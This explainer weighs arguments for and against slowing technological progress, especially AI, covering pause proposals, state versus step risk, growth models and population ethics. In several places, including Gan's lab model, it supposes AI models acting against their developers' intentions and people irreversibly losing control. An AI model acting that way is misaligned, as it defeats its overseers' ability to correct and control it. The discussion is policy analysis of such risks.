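# Should technological progress be slowed, and how should the case be argued?

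## What does it mean to slow a technology down?

Slowing a technology means deliberately making it advance later than it otherwise would. Scientists and governments have done this to human cloning, early experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced from different organisms) and biological weapons. Since about 2000, computer scientists, philosophers and, more recently, company executives have argued over whether to do the same to computing and artificial intelligence (AI). Those in favour say that machines may soon be capable enough to cause a catastrophe and that people need more time to prepare. Some opponents reply that during a delay, people will die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. Others think that restraint would leave the technology to the least careful developers.

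People who talk about slowing a technology down often mean different measures, and a good argument for one may not support another. For example, limiting chip production has little in common with delaying the release of a finished chatbot.

### Hardware, algorithms, training and release

Hardware progress is growth in the computation that a given sum of money buys. The usual yardstick is Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. Writers on AI have since stretched the name to cover the falling price of computation in general. The trend lasted because companies kept paying for research and new factories. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a doubling time of two years, which he called conservative. At that rate, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation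 after a decade. If the doubling time were three years, it would buy only about ten times as much. Governments might lengthen the doubling time by restricting the few factories that make advanced chips, a measure the pseudonymous writer gwern examined in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012).

Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same AI capability with less computation. These methods spread through papers and code, so slowing algorithmic progress means slowing research or its circulation. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) suggests that a journal could check a result and announce that it exists while keeping the details private. The physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

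Training is the long computation in which a developer fits a model to data. The standard example of a proposal to slow training is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

A developer can also finish a model and withhold it. In the week of the open letter, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Stopping only releases leaves the company free to train stronger models in private. Some people would prefer this. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) concludes that, under many of his assumptions, developers should move fast until they have the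 capability and then wait briefly before fully deploying it.

### Pace, pause, ban and sequence

Measures also differ in degree. The mildest slow development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks for this. He wants to make companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, but he does not want to halt training.

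If chip-making pauses for two years and then resumes at its old rate, every later advance comes two years late. A permanently lower rate makes the delay grow over time. If the doubling time rises from two years to three, a 32-fold gain takes fifteen years instead of ten, and the next 32-fold gain comes ten years late.

A ban has no end date. The best-known proposals would ban superintelligence, which Bostrom defined in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement whose signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly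 supports it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, want a treaty of unlimited duration that also covers computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Even they, as Bostrom reads them, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, so a ban differs little from a very long pause.

Another option is to change the order in which technologies arrive without changing the overall pace. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named this differential technological development, the strategy of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

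### Good, possible, acceptable

Writers on both sides tend to answer three questions at once, though the answers are independent: whether a slowdown would be good, whether anyone could achieve it, and whether the means are acceptable.

A scenario from Bostrom's 2002 paper shows that whether slowing a technology is desirable, whether it is possible, and whether the means are justified are separate questions. A laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost any structure atom by atom. Plans for self-copying devices that could destroy the biosphere are already on the internet, and a reliable defence is much harder to build than the devices. Almost anyone would agree that it would be good to keep the machine from spreading, but that may be impossible because other laboratories are close behind and some governments refuse to cooperate. Even if a coalition of states could stop the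 holdouts by force, it would still have to decide whether to attack a country that has attacked nobody. Bostrom thought that it should in a case this extreme, but a reader could agree that stopping the spread is desirable and possible and still reject the attack.

A treaty can also be desirable but unachievable. Even if some countries would never sign it, everyone might still be safer if they all did.

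### From relinquishment to the pause letter

The current debate goes back to Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and he had helped to design microprocessors. He had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010, but news of progress in molecular electronics led him to think that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which amounts to a doubling every eighteen months. He thought this much computing power would make intelligent robots possible.

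Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, but a small group with the right knowledge could make the products of these newer fields, which could then copy themselves. Companies were developing them for profit, so nobody had a reason to publicise the dangers. Joy rejected other ways out, including settling space, because it would leave most people behind. He also rejected a defensive shield of nanomachines, proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, because it might malfunction and attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. The only option he saw left was "relinquishment", in which people would give up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

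His main precedent was the US decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. These weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them creates new threats to itself. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

The precedent is too weak to support Joy's proposal. A government gave up a weapon it could do without, whereas Joy was asking companies to give up research with large civilian markets, and he never specified which research. He did recognize that inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and he expected people to strongly resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets.

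Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted both the forecasts and the dangers, and often defended them against sceptics, but he objected to the breadth of Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology is where a general trend towards smaller devices leads, and that many unconnected projects advance it, so there is no single effort to stop. He thought a broad ban would push the work underground, leave the expertise with terrorists and other irresponsible people, and deprive cancer patients of treatments. He preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For instance, nanotechnologists would agree never to build anything able to copy itself in the natural environment, or would design devices that must fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. He said he and Joy still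 differed over what level of relinquishment is "both feasible and desirable", a phrase that treats two separate questions as one.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people can manage such dangers. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, yet defences had kept the damage below a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers. He acknowledged that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that a deadlier threat would provoke a far stronger response. However, people developed the defences against viruses through repeated attacks and repairs, and a stronger response helps only if it comes before the first fatal failure.

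Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for a risk that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would be terrible, but it would not qualify because humanity could recover. Bostrom's definition does include permanent technological stagnation, so a sufficiently broad and lasting ban could itself be an existential disaster. Nobody can learn to handle existential risks by trial and error, but Bostrom still doubted that bans were the answer. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, though people could influence the speed and order of development. At the time, he wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it would help against other dangers and people would have to face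 its own dangers at some point anyway.

Few writers on AI risk discussed deliberate slowdown in the following years. In a 2012 essay, Gwern examined whether states could slow chip-making but left open whether they should. Ten years later, Grace complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed slowing AI down.

The open letter of March 2023 brought the idea to a wide public. Staff of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, wrote it in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the institute eventually counted more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories wanted all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would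 use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue.

Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant and what six months could achieve. The Future of Life Institute suggested defining power by a threshold in the total computation used in a training run, which most researchers accept as a rough measure. It conceded that the new regulators, audits and liability rules the signatories wanted would "undoubtedly" take longer than six months, but hoped a pause would gather political will for them. It also denied that rivals abroad would gain, because six months is too short to catch up. These answers are in tension, because a pause long enough to build the institutions might also be long enough for a rival to catch up.

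The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had halted certain recombinant DNA experiments, and at Asilomar they agreed on rules under which the research could continue. The AI laboratories did not follow their example. In The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher*, a supporter of the pause saw no sign that the industry was slowing down.

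By late 2026 some of the people who run the AI industry were asking for slower development. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Amodei published his call for slower development in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed it. Two days later President Trump rejected the idea, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Other critics objected to the means. David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar", told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily, and wanted product liability, rather than government approval, to discipline the industry (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Karpf shared Amodei's fear of a commercial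 race to the bottom but objected to letting the companies police themselves (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation that would include speed limits on AI's ability to build its own successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

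## Does more time make a dangerous technology safer?

It depends on whether the danger grows with time. A world with large nuclear arsenals runs some chance of war every year, so two years are roughly twice as dangerous as one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a danger that adds up with time spent in a given condition a state risk. When people switch on a machine more capable than any before it, the danger comes from making the advance, however long they take to get there. Bostrom called this a step risk, and other writers call it transition risk.

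A slowdown adds state risk because it prolongs every condition people pass through on the way to a new technology. It normally leaves step risk unchanged, because people still make the same advances, only later. More time therefore makes a technology safer only if people use the time to prepare.

### Adding up the risk

The hazard rate at any moment is the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard over a period adds up to H, the chance of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H), which is close to H when H is small.

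Suppose a technology takes ten years to develop. During that time the world faces a state hazard of 0.005 a year, and the advances along the way carry a total hazard of 0.10. H is then 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and the chance of catastrophe is about 14 per cent. If development takes twenty years instead, the accumulated state hazard doubles to 0.10, H rises to 0.20, and the chance of catastrophe rises to about 18 per cent. But if people use the extra decade to halve the hazard of the advances, H falls back to 0.15, and the slower path is as safe as the faster one. If they cut that hazard by more than half, the slower path is safer.

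Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applied this accounting to a leading AI laboratory. The state hazard comes from using a model that may act against its developers' intentions, and it builds up every month. The step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how much capability increases, not how quickly. Gan took the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the worked example, the most dangerous stretch of development lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

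Gan then tried a rule that cuts capability research from half of the laboratory's computing power to 7.7 per cent, which extends the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing in that time, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. That figure is only as reliable as the group's judgements, but whenever safety research is useless and there is any state hazard, keeping capability research to a smaller share of computing power throughout increases the risk.

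Pauses are a little different, because computing power can keep growing while a laboratory waits. In Gan's scenario, the laboratory passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster after the pause, so a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. If catching up quickly were itself dangerous, as people who worry about overhang believe, the pause could raise the chance of catastrophe instead.

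People who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette treat all the danger as step risk, because a player who waits an hour before pulling the trigger is no safer. Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. A patient who waits may find a better surgeon, but the disease may kill them first.

Delay can also lower step risk directly, even if nobody prepares. A permanent halt avoids the risk of an advance altogether because the advance is never made. Slower progress also lowers step risk if running ten risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another.

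### What people could do with the time

Safety researchers could use extra time to learn how to give models the goals that developers intend, see what happens inside them, and test them. What they learn about one model can also protect people from the next. Nobody has measured how much protection a month of this work provides. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the hazard every 2.9 months. The final model needs about 5.8 halvings to meet the regulator's limit, which takes at least 17 months. If safety research is half as productive, it takes 34 months, but the regulator cannot allow more than 30 because a rival would catch up.

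Legislators and regulators could also use the time to draft laws, hire staff and learn which rules work. More computing power does little to speed this up. Institutions that take a decade to respond to a new technology would also cope much better if the economy grew more slowly. An economy that grows by 4 per cent a year doubles in about 18 years, while one that grows by 1 per cent takes about 70. However, governments can waste a delay. The Future of Life Institute hoped that a pause would build political will for new rules, but a pause might also convince politicians that the problem had gone away.

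Finally, a slower pace gives people longer to use each generation of systems before the next arrives. They can find failures while those failures still do little harm, and developers then know more about what the next system will do. Learning this way adds state risk, because people must be using the weaker systems. It also helps only if strong systems fail in ways that weak ones have already shown.

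### Does safety research have to wait for the systems it studies?

Someone who worried about AI in 2000 could not run experiments on a large language model. If safety research requires access to the systems it studies, a year's delay in 2000 would have improved safety very little, and a year's delay just before the first dangerous system would improve it much more. Amodei has argued that safety researchers who work with current models learn much more than their predecessors could a few years earlier. Bostrom's advice to move fast at first and wait later depends partly on the same idea.

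Gan tested how far this changes the best time for a pause. Later research may be more productive, and its findings have less time to go out of date, but a later pause gives no protection from the earlier models. When a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage, the laboratory does best to pause at the start. In a version of the scenario where early research yields little and its findings go out of date, the best twelve-month pause begins at month 9.2 of 18 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points.

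So the objection is a good reason to delay later, but waiting until the very end is risky. One of the rules Gan examined requires laboratories to do their research with older models, which slows development most towards the end. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the rule's effect on the chance of catastrophe ranged from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. Rules that moved computing power into safety research early lowered the risk under every set of assumptions.

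The objection is also stronger against some slowdowns than others. When a laboratory pauses, its researchers can still study its best current model. Slowing the whole economy decades before anyone has built a dangerous system gives researchers nothing comparable to study. The strongest argument for such an early slowdown assumes that the essential safety work is theoretical.

### The sequential-work argument

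Yudkowsky (2013) made this argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* FAI stands for "Friendly AI", his term for AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for people. He expected the future to depend on whether somebody built it before somebody else built a powerful AI without such goals. He thought the main obstacle was developing a theory of how an AI could keep improving itself without its goals drifting. Researchers would have to do this work in sequence, because each insight would depend on the one before. But unfriendly AI might come from many teams cobbling together many pieces, using a lot of computing power to make up for what they did not understand.

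Economic growth pays for more researchers and computers, so it speeds up work that people can do in parallel more than work they must do in sequence. Suppose building a dangerous system takes 1,000 researcher-years, which any number of people can divide, and making it safe takes 20 insights that must come one at a time, a year each. With 40 people working on capability, the system arrives after 25 years, five years after the safety work is finished. If a richer world employs 80, the system arrives after 12.5 years, when the safety researchers have only 12 insights, no matter how many colleagues they have hired.

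Yudkowsky concluded that slower growth would be good news, because he would rather have until 2055 than until 2035 to work on safety. He knew growth would also bring money and talent to that work, but thought it would help dangerous development more. He did not recommend sabotaging the economy, because any one person's effect on growth would be tiny and many ways of reducing it would be risky. He wanted to know whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to increase growth when they arose.

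Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under Yudkowsky's post that the argument depended on a long list of claims all being true. He gave none of them more than even odds and put the chance that all were true below 1 per cent. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look impossible by breaking one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes. A sceptic could have done this with the moon landing before 1969. Yudkowsky's reply is a fair warning about the method, but it does not show that safety work is more sequential.

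Other readers questioned that. One argued that Moore's law may be closer to its sequential limit than safety research is, because the chip industry already has all the money it can use. If so, extra money would do more for safety research, which is neglected. I think this is the most damaging reply to the argument as it stood in 2013. In my example of twenty insights, I assumed that safety researchers were already working as fast as the sequence allowed, but a field with a handful of researchers probably wasn't. Another reader pointed out that institutions such as peer review already help mathematicians divide up work that looks sequential.

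Growth is also a crude measure of what matters for AI. One reader noted that a cold war between China and the United States would slow both economies while speeding up research on technology with military uses. Several others thought stagnation would damage politics. Voters in a stagnant democracy might accept more technological risk to restore growth, and pay less attention to people who urge caution. These replies don't refute the logic of the sequential argument, but they make it a weak guide to the economy as a whole. It applies better to measures that slow capability research without slowing safety research.

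### Does the general pace matter at all?

*On Progress and Prosperity* (2014), which Christiano published a year after this exchange, questions the more common belief that, since progress has made lives better for centuries, speeding it up must be one of the best things anyone can do. Christiano agreed with this for the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred, but not for the very long run.

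Christiano argues that progress has helped because better technology improves life now and makes it easier to develop still better technology. But growth cannot go on for ever. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1 per cent of its current rate for 1 per cent of the Sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be about 10¹⁴⁰ times as valuable as modern society. Progress must level off long before then, and people who live after that will be equally well off whether it levelled off early or late. If someone had replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, and then the same history would have followed a hundred years early.

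Faster progress could still matter in the long run if it helped humanity survive. But Christiano argued that people create almost all the dangers that could permanently change the future, so faster progress brings the dangers forward about as much as the solutions. A reader objected that the timing of asteroids and hostile aliens doesn't depend on human progress. Christiano put the chance of all such events below 0.01 per cent a year. An extra year of progress would help only if the disaster struck in the one year when it made the difference, so the benefit is very small.

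Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows how the value of faster progress depends on what brings humanity to an end. Ord draws the quality of life as a rising curve and asks what happens if all progress comes a year earlier. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance when the Sun burns out, people skip a year at today's quality and gain one at the much higher final quality. If progress itself causes the end, perhaps through a weapon that someone eventually invents, the end also comes a year earlier, so people lose a year and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

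Even a small chance of a fixed end date can justify progress. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, a chance above 10 per cent makes the year's advance worthwhile on average. Ord does not say which ending is more likely or claim that progress is bad. He argues that historians can show how much progress has improved lives without showing whether it also shortens humanity's future.

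Christiano and Ord both discuss advancing all kinds of progress together. Neither argument shows that a pause in AI would be useless, because safety researchers could keep working during the pause.

### The case for going faster

If the main danger is state risk, faster progress can reduce the total risk by shortening the time people spend in danger. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, build their case for growth on this. The latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high, because growth brings technical solutions sooner and makes people rich enough to pay for safety.

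Trammell and Aschenbrenner's December 2024 version begins with a hazard rate that depends only on the level of technology. The total hazard is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level and the total halves. This holds even if the next few levels are more dangerous than today's, provided that later ones become safe quickly enough. If they never do, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed.

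Stagnation guarantees disaster in this model, because even a small constant hazard eventually causes one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept recurring, they would presumably fail to survive one of the standoffs.

To explain why later levels of technology should be safe, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. They write the hazard rate as a constant times A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. Better technology raises the hazard rate, and giving up consumption lowers it. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society can make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all its new wealth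 on protection.

A poor society has urgent uses for its money, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the planner spends more and more on safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have used the same idea to explain why pollution often gets worse and then better as countries develop. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if each doubling of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the one before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence supports this condition.

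They also ran a simulation with 2 per cent growth and a present hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden jump ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

### Where the case for speed fails

The calculation holds only if everything that affects safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast other technology advances. Speeding up other technology can then turn a finite total hazard into an infinite one and reduce the chance of survival to zero. Yudkowsky had a similar fear because he thought more money would do little to speed up the theory needed for safety.

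Another weak point is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption that policy eventually strikes the right balance between safety and consumption. They acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their result. In practice, AI companies compete, and no central planner sets their safety budgets. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models such a race. In the model, giving every firm more resources always makes advanced AI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the firms are above or below a cutoff.

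According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's original model made consumption the source of the danger, when technology is a more plausible source. The 2024 version largely meets this objection, because in it technology raises the hazard directly. It is harder to dismiss the objection of a reader quoted in *Existential risk and economic growth*, a discussion of the early draft, that faster growth seemed to increase the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. That period matters most to people who expect dangerous AI within decades.

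Step risk is the hardest case for the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard as depending on the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is one, speed doesn't change the total risk. If it is above one, slower progress is safer unless policy responds. With a good policy response, faster progress can still be safer, but in their model this depends partly on one safety measure covering many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory needs its own.

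The latest version allows for a trade-off between the two kinds of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the safest growth rate "remains positive" "as long as there is any state risk at all" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest choice, but the safest rate could still be lower than today's.

Some readers have drawn a much stronger conclusion. *AI acceleration*, an article on the 2024 version in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to AI risk. That is true of state risk, but if the danger lies in the steps themselves, people face all ten at either pace, and the faster pace leaves them fifteen fewer years to prepare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

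Their own numbers also suggest that a little preparation would be enough to justify a delay. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. Waiting would be safer if people could use those ten years to cut the risk from advanced AI by more than that. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent would need to expect only a modest improvement to favour waiting. Someone who thinks it is well below 1 per cent, or that nuclear war and engineered diseases are far more dangerous than the simulation assumes, should prefer speed.

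### Changing the order instead

Differential technological development avoids much of this dispute because it does not require slowing everything. Suppose that a fast way to make vaccines and an easy way to engineer deadly viruses would both arrive in ten years. Delaying both by three years would leave people just as unprotected when the virus technology arrives. Delaying only the virus technology would give them three years to build up vaccine production while the rest of the economy keeps growing.

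Writers who disagree about how fast technology should advance overall agree that it matters which technologies advance first. Christiano considered the balance between creating and solving problems about ten times as important as overall speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that if transformative AI could arrive soon, even a few years of differential development could be quite valuable.

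Ord notes that if progress as a whole turned out to be harmful but some parts were good, the other parts would have to be worse than average. Anyone who accepted this would have a reason to delay those parts as well as to promote the good ones.

In practice, safety research is hard to separate from capability research. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that invention was hardly separable from the scientific inquiry beneath it. AI illustrates the difficulty, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Pausing capability research while safety research continues is a form of differential development, and it would require regulators to decide which research counts as safety. Gan points out that regulators can detect large amounts of computing power and distinguish training a model from running it, but would find it harder to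 distinguish safety research from capability research. A company could then keep improving its models under the name of safety, and the delay would provide less protection than the regulators expected.

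## Whose interests count when progress is delayed?

Even if a slowdown makes a catastrophe less likely, people may die waiting for the technology it delays. Bostrom puts the number of deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, now give 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 173,000 a day. How much these deaths count against a slowdown depends on how many of them faster progress could prevent, and on whether people who have not been born yet count too.

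### Which deaths could faster progress prevent?

According to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, about 60 million people died in 2023. Heart disease killed 32 per cent of them, cancer 18 per cent, infectious diseases about 14 per cent, and accidents roughly 4 per cent.

If new treatments could prevent half of all deaths from heart disease and cancer, a slowdown that delayed them by a year would allow about 15 million preventable deaths, a quarter of the year's total. Many of the people saved by the treatments would be old and would soon die of something else. Anyone who blames a delay for all 170,000 deaths a day has to assume that faster progress would stop ageing itself. Bostrom comes close to this assumption when he supposes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about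 1,400.

He doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines have to go through clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world. A year's delay does no less harm when trials are slow, since the cure still arrives a year later. But the people who die because of the delay are those the cure would have saved in its first year, perhaps decades from now, since people who die this year would have died at either pace.

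Poverty also kills people. About 14,000 children under five die every day, and Our World in Data estimates that vaccines, basic medicines, rehydration and better care for newborns could save a large share of them. All of these already exist, but the families lack money and working health services. Economic growth would therefore help them more than a discovery would, and slower growth would keep them poor for longer.

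This is a strong argument against slowing the whole economy. It is weaker against a pause in training the largest AI models, because such a pause would leave most medical research and economic growth in place, at least until AI becomes a main source of both. Governments and donors could also pay for the existing treatments however fast technology progresses.

### The impersonal view

On the impersonal view, a loss occurs when people who could have had good lives never exist. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the size of this loss if humanity is slow to settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own.

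He began with about 10¹³ stars. Using designs that engineers had already sketched, an advanced civilisation could get about 10⁴² computer operations a second from the energy and material around each star. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the civilisation could run 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 10²⁹ fewer.

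For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also gave a figure for biological humans. If each star supports ten billion of them, the supercluster holds 10²³ people, and each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

Both estimates assume that the future lives would be worth living. The argument is aimed at utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, but it also applies to anyone who thinks that a good life adds the same value no matter when someone lives it or how many other people exist.

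Bostrom concluded from these numbers that utilitarians should put safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. Suppose that the settled future lasts a billion years and is equally good throughout. A delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, and raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point gains at least as much. This is why he wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by one chance in a billion.

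The number of future people makes no difference to this comparison, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the gain from safety. A reader who thinks 10³⁸ is absurd can use a much smaller number and get the same answer, as long as the future is very long. The meaning of "astronomical waste" has changed accordingly. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase today usually mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, rather than the loss from expanding late.

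Someone who holds the impersonal view doesn't have to favour a slowdown. If faster growth gets humanity through a dangerous period sooner, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it may, the same arithmetic supports speeding up. A permanent halt would also be an extremely large loss on this view, so a pause that cuts the risk from AI by two percentage points but has a 3 per cent chance of turning into a permanent ban would do more harm than good.

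The usual complaint about the impersonal view is that living people hardly matter in it, because people who may never exist vastly outnumber them. Counting so many possible people also makes tiny risks look intolerable. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) considers a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The expected death toll is 8,000 if we count only people alive today, and ten billion if we add the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future. On some estimates of how many people could live if we settle space, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ means trillions of expected deaths. Anyone who took that literally would have to avoid even everyday actions such as crossing a street.

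Häggström sympathizes with the impersonal view, but he now considers it an impractical detour in arguments about AI. If AI might kill everybody by 2030, people have reason enough to be careful for their own sake.

### The person-affecting view

On the person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody who already exists, so never being born harms nobody. A slowdown also can't do much harm to people in the distant future, as Bostrom explains in a footnote. Almost any large policy changes which couples have children and when, so a faster world and a slower one would soon contain different people. Someone born in the slower world can't complain about the slowdown, because they would not exist without it.

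On this view, extinction is bad because it kills the people alive when it happens. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that it would take an average of 40 years of life from each of six billion people. He considered this a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease, so someone with this view would want to prevent extinction but would also have other urgent problems to address.

The prospect of much longer lives turns this into an argument for speed. Bostrom thought technological forecasts were too unreliable for anyone to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension within the lifetime of people now alive below about 1 per cent. Some of them might then live for an extremely long time, provided that humanity survived and they themselves lived until the technology arrived. A utilitarian who counts only existing people therefore has to weigh the danger of a global catastrophe against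 the certainty that people will die of old age before the technology arrives.

About 0.8 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people died in 2025. Suppose superintelligence would save everyone still alive when it arrived if it went well, and kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay would then save more living people than it lost only if it cut the chance of failure by roughly 0.8 percentage points. On the impersonal view, a cut of one in a billion was enough. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about waiting, because one of them needs each year of delay to reduce the risk about eight million times as much as the other does.

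Even so, the person-affecting view can favour a delay. If five more years of research would cut the chance of failure from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, waiting would lead to the deaths of about 4 per cent of living people but would save more than that.

The view can appeal even to people who aren't thinking of themselves. It isn't obvious that an altruist should create new happy people while existing people are suffering, and doctors and governments usually try to help the people who are already here. But the view has consequences that are hard to accept. If an earlier generation had found a slim chance of immortality, it could have used the same reasoning to justify risking all later human history for it. And if everyone alive became infertile but otherwise lived happily to old age, then on a strict person-affecting view there would be little to regret in the end of humanity.

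### Do living people care what happens after them?

The main objection to using the person-affecting view to set a date for superintelligence is that existing people have wishes that go beyond their own health and lifespan. Many want their children to have children, or want humanity to continue. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström writes that he cares about future generations and that Bostrom's calculation leaves this concern out. He also doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

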